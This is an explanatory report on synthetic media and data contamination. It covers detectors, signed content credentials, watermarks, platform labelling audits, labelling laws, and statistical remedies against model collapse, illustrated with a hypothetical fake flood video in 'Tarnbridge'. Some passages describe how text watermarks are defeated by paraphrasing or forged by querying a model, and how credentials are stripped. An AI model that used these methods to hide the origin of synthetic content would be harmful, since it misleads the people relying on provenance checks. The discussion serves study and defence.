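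Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged AI images 38 times as often as real ones, so a flag is strong evidence that an image is synthetic. Its acceptance of an image is weak evidence that the image is real, because if half of the images in a collection were synthetic, 29% of those it accepted would still be synthetic.

Video results vary just as much. *TRACE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 92% across 11 generators at a 5% false-alarm rate. The lowest accuracy was 83%, on Sora. The paper describes all 11 as absent from training, but they appear to include Open-Sora, whose videos were used to train the detector. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86% accurate on one unfamiliar generator but clearly weaker on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. Its accuracy was 37% on one set of videos generated from still images.

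*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) includes a fake video of a rocket launch that continues from a real frame and keeps much of its layout and lighting. A Tarnbridge fabricator could likewise start a video from a photograph of Mill Street, so checking local landmarks would not reveal the fake.

### Signed records of origin

A generator or camera can attach a record of origin when it creates a file. Content credentials do this with signed metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard that OpenAI and Google use.

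The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a manifest, together with statements such as "created with an AI tool", and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and compare the hash with one computed from the file. Editing software can add signed entries that build up a history.

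The check fails if someone changes a pixel or a statement without signing a new entry. But someone can also delete the whole manifest, which leaves nothing to check and makes the file look like any other file without credentials.

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key made these statements about this file, not that the events in the picture happened. If a Tarnbridge resident films a screen playing the fabricated flood video, the signed credential from her camera can accurately label the result as a camera recording. Similarly, a credential that labels a picture as AI-generated does not show that what it depicts is false.

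Credentials can still settle some disputes about real footage. If the video of the Glasgow fire had carried a signed date and place, it would have been hard to present as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. This works only if the camera's clock and location can be trusted and the credential stays attached to the video.

### Watermarks in the content

A watermark is part of the content, so deleting the metadata does not remove it. One method for watermarking text, which Sadasivan and colleagues tested, uses a secret key and the previous token to put some of the possible next tokens on a "green list". The language model favours green tokens as it writes. To detect the watermark, a checker with the key counts the green tokens in a text.

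Suppose the key marks half of all tokens green at each step. A 200-token text by someone who does not know the key will have about 100 green tokens, give or take about seven. The chance of such a text having at least 140 is roughly one in 100 million. The watermark makes machine text statistically very different from human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between them can be close to 1, and the limit on detectors is no longer a serious obstacle.

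Paraphrasing can weaken a text watermark by replacing the tokens that carry it. In Sadasivan and colleagues' test, the detector identified 99.8% of watermarked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. After another language model paraphrased the passages once, the detector identified 80.7% or 54.6% of them, depending on the paraphrasing model. After five rounds of paraphrasing, it identified fewer than 20%.

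Researchers have also forged a watermark. They queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate which words the watermark favours after each of 181 common words. They then used these estimates to help people write sentences that the detector classed as machine-made. A watermark is therefore weaker proof of origin if an attacker can learn its pattern.

Google's SynthID places an invisible watermark in images, which The Decoder says should survive edits such as cropping. NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro generator, and Gemini still identified all five as AI-generated. Five images are too few to establish a high detection rate, because the result is also consistent with a true rate of about 50%. A Google spokesperson told NewsGuard that the check works only for Google's own content, so a negative result doesn't rule out that a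 video came from another company's generator, such as Sora.

| Evidence | What a positive result shows | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector score | The content resembles known synthetic items | Unfamiliar topics, generators or edits |
| Watermark | The content carries a particular generator's pattern | Paraphrasing, heavy editing or forgery |
| Content credential | The key holder signed these statements about the file | Someone removes the metadata |

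### How marks get lost

A mark of origin can be lost even when nobody is trying to deceive. In The Decoder's test of Sora, saving a file by right-clicking removed its content credentials, while using the download button kept them. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a user's test of Sora in which only videos downloaded without the visible watermark had credentials. Both tests are small, and their results may depend on the date or type of account.

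Social media platforms also remove credentials. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major platforms, and all eight stripped its credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. A crawler that collected the uploaded copies would have found no credentials.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested how often platforms label AI content. In an early audit, it published 516 AI posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). A reporter repeated the test in March 2026 for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%).

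Some of these failures happened because platforms did not read every type of mark. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that Meta's generator writes its label into a standard metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's.

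A file that has no label on a platform may therefore still carry a mark. The audits used only generators from three large companies that mark their output. Some other generators add no mark, so the share of all synthetic content that receives a label could be lower than the audits found.

### What a missing mark means

Suppose that 35% of the items in a collection are synthetic, the same as Pew's figure for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, and that 40% of the synthetic items keep a readable AI mark. Out of 1,000 items, 350 are synthetic, of which 140 have a mark and 210 do not. The 650 real items also have no AI mark, so 210 of the 860 unmarked items, or 24%, are synthetic.

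More generally, if a fraction π of the items is synthetic and a fraction s of those keep a mark, the synthetic share of unmarked items is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

| Synthetic items that keep a mark | Synthetic share of unmarked items |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35% |
| 14% (Instagram's labelling rate) | 32% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 67% (LinkedIn's and Pinterest's rate) | 15% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 98% | 1% |

Removing marked items is worthwhile, because nearly all of them are synthetic. But treating everything else as real works only if almost every synthetic item keeps its mark. In the 40% example, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, so it only slightly lowers the odds that the item is synthetic.

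A developer can run a detector on the unmarked items. If the detector performed as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on circulating images, removing the items it flagged would reduce the synthetic share from 24% to about 12%. The reduction would probably be smaller, because general-purpose models identify some synthetic images by their visible marks, and these items have none.

The 35% and 40% are averages, and synthetic items from people who want to deceive are the most likely to lack a mark. A missing mark may therefore be even weaker evidence that a dramatic clip of Mill Street from an unknown account is real.

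### Which marks the law requires

In December 2026, marking duties apply in the European Union, China and California, but each law leaves gaps.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's material. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this to viewers, but people acting privately need not. Article 50 places no marking duty on platforms that only host the result.

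China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Providers of AI generators must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for content that could mislead the public, add a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers, and users must declare synthetic content they post. A provider may omit the visible or audible label if a user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The rules do not cover developers who offer no service to the public in China.

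California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer the public a free tool to check for it. The law does not cover text. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and, where feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it.

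If Tarnbridge were in the EU, Article 50 would require the provider of the video generator to mark the flood video. The private resident who reposted it without its caption would not have to disclose that it was synthetic, and the platform could remove the generator's mark on upload without breaching the article.

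## What keeps a learner accurate when some data cannot be labelled?

Some synthetic reports will remain among the genuine ones even after the Tarnbridge council removes every item that is marked as synthetic or flagged by a detector. Keeping the old data limits how far the council's own models drift, but does little to protect against fabricated reports of recent events. The other remedies mostly bring in information from outside the unlabelled file, so their value depends on the source of that information.

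### Selecting outputs with a verifier

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects synthetic examples before a model trains on them. It can help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network built like a language model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a grid of other numbers. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that close in only 19.2%.

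Suppose a fraction p of generated yes-or-no labels is wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier with unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate below this breakdown point and always wrong above it. Without a verifier, correct and wrong labels are equally likely to be kept (φ = ψ), and the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful.

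The eigenvalue experiment showed a more gradual version of this. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that had generated them, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect verifier rejected every answer more than 1% off, accuracy nearly doubled. Even with a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model outperformed the old one.

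In mathematics and coding, the verifier can be a calculation or a set of tests, and neither depends on what people have posted online.

Feng and colleagues' other experiment, on news summaries, had no check of this kind. The researchers had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, summarise news articles, then retrained it on a selection of the summaries. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with ones written by professionals worked best. Training on the top eighth produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. But this method needed human summaries of all the articles, which the synthetic ones were supposed to replace. When the stronger Llama-3 selected the summaries instead, the results were about the same as with random selection. None of the scores in this experiment measured whether a news story was true.

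### Why a verifier can make news worse

Suppose a chatbot verifies generated statements about whether Mill Street flooded last Tuesday. Of the 12 web pages about that day, nine repeat the false video's claim. If the chatbot compares each statement with one page chosen at random, it accepts a true statement a quarter of the time and a false one three-quarters of the time. The breakdown point falls to 25%, from 50% with no verifier. If the chatbot goes by the majority of the 12 pages, it accepts every false statement and rejects every true one.

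*ToE* (2026), which proposes a system for checking claims, cites experiments in which AI-written misinformation in search results led language models to wrong conclusions. It adds that detectors based on writing style fail when false text differs from true text only in a few factual details.

Choosing expert sources reduces the problem but does not remove it. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a 9% misinformation rate in Twitter communities of professionals who use public material to investigate events. A program that collects their posts starts with that error rate in its data.

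*Attacks by Content* (2025) proposes that AI systems consult databases of earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. This could work well for an old fire relabelled as a missile strike, but a new claim may have no fact-check yet.

### What repeated or strict selection costs

A model that trains repeatedly on what a verifier accepts gradually comes to match the verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves this for linear regression. Suppose floods on Mill Street average 50 centimetres deep, the model's estimate is 46, and the verifier tends to accept readings around 52. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the estimate reaches 50 after five rounds, and the method appears to have worked. But the estimate keeps rising, to 51.4 by round ten and eventually to 52. With a stricter verifier, it approaches 52 faster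 but still settles there.

The paper also tested this on a generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real images. When a classifier trained on 60,000 real images selected from its output, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off, close to the quality of one trained on all 60,000. With classifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator levelled off early or got worse.

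Strict selection also throws away a lot of data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier that measures every error exactly and accepts an example if its error is at or below a chosen threshold. Once the threshold is small, dividing it by ten leaves roughly a tenth as many examples. They prove that lowering the threshold can increase the final error, even with exact measurements. The model then has fewer examples to learn from, and in some conditions these are mostly ones it already got right. This can happen when engineers update only some of a model's parameters, which they often do to reduce computation.

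### Giving batches different weights

Engineers who have no verifier may still know when each batch of data arrived. Amin and colleagues study how a learner can use this information in two standard problems, mean estimation and classification.

In mean estimation, the learner has to estimate the average of a distribution from samples. Suppose the first batch consists of 100 gauge readings from Mill Street, and each later batch mixes ten new gauge readings with 90 that the latest model generated. The average of batch t is then

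Xₜ = αμ̂ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)μ + eₜ

where μ is the true average, μ̂ₜ₋₁ is the previous model's estimate, α is the synthetic share (here 0.9) and eₜ is the sampling error.

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the estimate with the smallest average loss on all the data so far, which here is the plain average of all the readings. Amin and colleagues prove that this estimate still converges to the truth for any α below 1. The error variance falls in proportion to 1/t if α is below one half, as it does with clean data, and in proportion to 1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾ if α is above one half. When α is 90%, halving the error variance eventually takes about 32 times as many batches.

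The first batch contains ten times as many real readings as any later one, but the equal average gives every batch the same weight. Amin and colleagues therefore give each later batch 1 − α times the weight of the first, and prove that this is better than equal weighting when α is close enough to 1. The Mill Street example gives these figures, where σ² is the variance of a single reading.

| What the engineers do with 50 batches | Error variance |
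| --- | --- |
| Use only the first batch | 0.0100σ² |
| Weight all batches equally | 0.0088σ² |
| Give later batches a tenth of the weight | 0.0077σ² |
| Use the best possible weights | 0.0067σ² |
| Average only the 590 real readings, if they have labels | 0.0017σ² |

Even with the best weights, a learner recovers little of the information that the missing labels would have provided, because each later batch average has only (1 − α)², or 1%, as much information about μ as the first.

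In classification, the learner looks for a rule that assigns the right label to each example. Amin and colleagues use a version of the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework with one fixed true rule, in which the learner succeeds if the share of cases where its rule disagrees with the true one falls towards zero. Empirical risk minimisation, which here means choosing the rule with the fewest errors so far, can stop improving when α is above one half. The proof shows how the learner can keep mislabelling a rare case permanently.

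Suppose again that one report in 100 concerns Chapel Lane. If the first batch of 100 contains none, which happens 37% of the time, the model has to guess the label. If it guesses wrong, each later Chapel Lane label repeats the mistake with probability α. The model chooses the majority label, so it stays wrong as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones. The chance that they do so from the first label onward, without interruption, is 2α − 1, or 80% when α is 0.9.

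The theorem guarantees an average error of at least (2α − 1)/(8n) for batches of n examples, which is only 0.1% here. An engineer checking overall accuracy would hardly notice this error, but the model could be wrong about Chapel Lane forever.

The paper gives two algorithms that avoid this. The first occasionally releases a model that guesses at random, so the synthetic labels in the next batch favour neither answer and the true labels determine which answer is more common. Engineers have to know which batches followed a random model, and users sometimes get a useless model. The second algorithm learns from labels that contradict the previous model, so it needs the earlier models and the value of α. Ignoring slowly changing factors, halving the error takes four times as many batches with the second algorithm and 16 times as many with the first.

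Web data seldom come with this information. A developer may know when a crawler collected a page but not which company's model wrote it.

### Checking against a river gauge

Reference data such as sensor readings can help even when nobody knows who made the fakes. Suppose the Tarnbridge river gauge shows a normal level on 99.9% of dry days and on only 1% of days when Mill Street floods. A normal reading then has a likelihood ratio, of flood to dry, of 0.01/0.999, or about 0.01.

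The viral clip has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the odds of a flood before any evidence are 1 to 99. With both the clip and a normal gauge reading, the odds become

(1/99) × 3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003

which is a probability of about 0.03%. Thousands of reposts leave it unchanged. But if the program counts every copy as new evidence, ten copies are enough to give an 86% chance of a flood despite the gauge. The council therefore needs the gauge and a correct way of counting copies.

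A gauge measures only the river, so it would miss a flood on Chapel Lane caused by a blocked drain. If its feed froze at a normal level, its readings would contradict every genuine clip of a flood, and a second gauge on the same faulty connection would not help.

Repeated comparisons with reference data can expose drift in a model. Tarnbridge answers that agreed with the gauge and inspection log fell from 95 in 100 to 78, a drop much too large to put down to chance. A fall from 95% to 93% would be harder to establish. The engineers would need about 1,100 independent questions in each test for that difference to be twice its standard error.

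For text, the reference can be an archive with reliable dates. *SynthSentry* compares new collections with text written before chatbots became common. People's writing also changes for other reasons, so a difference from the archive is not proof of contamination. The paper's small training test found no loss of accuracy from contaminated text, so it could not show that removing suspect text restores accuracy. It did show that removing more text than was synthetic is risky.

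### Auditing a small sample

The worst-case limits on Tarnbridge's flood rate required an upper limit on the share of fabricated reports, which the reports alone could not provide. An audit can provide one. Suppose inspectors pick 400 reports at random from a file of a million and investigate each one. They find that 48, or 12%, are fabricated. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

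so the true share is probably between 8.8% and 15.2%. The margin would be almost the same for a file of ten million. Halving it would take four times as many investigations. If the inspectors had checked 300 reports and found no fabrications, they could be 95% confident that the share was below about 1%.

If 30% of all the reports say "flooded" and up to 15.2% are fabricated, the worst-case formula gives a true flood rate of between 17.5% and 35.4%. The audited reports also allow a direct estimate. If 88 of the 352 genuine ones say "flooded", the rate is 25%, give or take 4.5 points, which is a narrower range than the million unchecked reports give.

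The margin accounts only for chance in sampling. If the inspectors had mistaken half of the fabricated reports for genuine ones, they would have estimated the share at about 6%, and the calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

An audit of a whole collection can also include too few of the items that matter. A random 400 of the 1,012 Tarnbridge web pages would include only roughly five of the 12 pages about last Tuesday, so the council should sample recent pages separately. To estimate the exposure share, it would have to sample what people saw, counting a clip with a thousand views a thousand times.

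### Counting each source once

Removing duplicates is the simplest way to avoid counting reposts as confirmation. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, so a program can find them quickly. Cropped or compressed copies have different hashes, so the program compares fingerprints that change only slightly after small edits. For articles, it can look for long runs of shared words. It then groups the matches, looks for the earliest upload and counts each group as one source.

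Deleting duplicates can also remove genuine evidence. Two residents who independently see water on Mill Street may submit identical entries through the council's web form. A program that compares only the content would delete one of them, although they are separate observations. To keep both, the council has to know who sent each entry.

Removing duplicates does not catch articles that describe the same false video in different words. *Attacks by Content* cites research showing that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, so the number of websites can be a poor guide to the number of independent sources. A better method is to trace each article to its evidence. The nine false pages about Tuesday count as one source if they all rely on one clip, and the three genuine pages also count as one if they all quote the same gauge reading. The council then has to decide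 whether it trusts the gauge more than an anonymous clip.

Sources can also be partly independent. When estimating an average, m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Suppose a thousand people estimate the depth of the water, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because many of them are relying on the same video. Together they are worth about two independent estimates.

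### Correcting a recommender for exposure

A recommender's click log has a related problem, because people can click only on what the app shows them. Suppose that 10,000 people open the Tarnbridge video app. Each has a 90% chance of seeing the fabricated flood video and a 1% chance of seeing the council's gauge clip. The video gets 2,700 clicks and the clip gets eight. Dividing each total by the chance of being shown gives

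2,700 / 0.9 = 3,000 and 8 / 0.01 = 800

These are estimates of how many clicks each would have received if everyone had seen it. The method, called inverse propensity weighting, makes the gap much smaller. But the estimate for the gauge clip is unreliable, with a standard error of about 280, because it is based on eight clicks.

The correction is impossible for an item that had no chance of being shown. Engineers can solve this with random exploration, where the app fills a small share of places in the feed with randomly chosen candidates. Users then see some videos they do not want, and learning about each candidate is slow. If one place in 100 is random and there are 1,000 candidates, the app has to fill 10 million places to show each candidate 100 times at random, and news may be out of date by then.

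Random places would also let a platform estimate what share of its candidate videos is synthetic, which outsiders such as Kapwing cannot do.

However, neither method can correct for people's preferences. After the adjustment, the fabricated video still beats the gauge clip 3,000 to 800 because more people want to watch it. Fake accounts can even benefit from the correction, since one fake click on a video that only 1% of users see counts as 100.

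Few researchers have tested such fixes over repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that had done so with simulated or live users. They cite simulations in which a fix worked at first but failed in the long run. Just over half of the 24 measured only performance, often by clicks or ranking quality, and the flood video would score well on clicks.

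### Whether cleaning can keep up

A developer who cleans a collection once may have to do it again when new synthetic text arrives. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models this process with the equations of an epidemic. The two populations are data collections and AI models. Either counts as "infected" when its synthetic share is high enough to reduce quality measurably. Infected models contaminate collections with their output, and infected collections contaminate the models that train on them. A small amount of contamination spreads if

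R₀ = √( β₁β₂ / ((γ₁ + τ₁)(γ₂ + τ₂)) )

is greater than 1, where 1 refers to data and 2 to models. The β terms are the rates of contamination. The recovery rate γ₁ stands for finding and removing synthetic text, and γ₂ for retraining models on clean data. The τ terms are the rates at which data go out of date and developers retire models. In the version Wang recommends, cleaned collections and retrained models can become contaminated again, which does not change the threshold.

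In the main scenario, R₀ is 2.62. Removing synthetic text could bring it below 1 on its own only if the removal rate, γ₁, rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 a month. According to an appendix, halving γ₁ reduces R₀, but the formula gives a higher value of about 3.4.

Wang simulated the scenarios using rates assembled from publicly available figures and assumptions, and did not fit the full model to observations of contamination spreading. The estimate of β₁ relies on six values for the synthetic share of web text, which rise from 5% in January 2023 to 74% in April 2025. The last value is a projection, about three times the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for all pages more than a year later.

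The calculation of β₁ also adds the data's recovery and turnover rates to the observed growth. With the other rates in the main scenario unchanged, it would give an R₀ of about 1.9 even if the synthetic share had not grown. All three of Wang's scenarios have an R₀ above 1, but this is weak evidence that contamination is spreading in the real world.

Wang also ran training experiments with GPT-2, separately from the equations. When each generation trained only on synthetic text, perplexity on real encyclopaedia articles rose from 33.5 to 126.9 over seven generations. When half of each training set was fresh real text, perplexity rose only to 35.9. With that mixture, using synthetic text from five models instead of one made no detectable difference.
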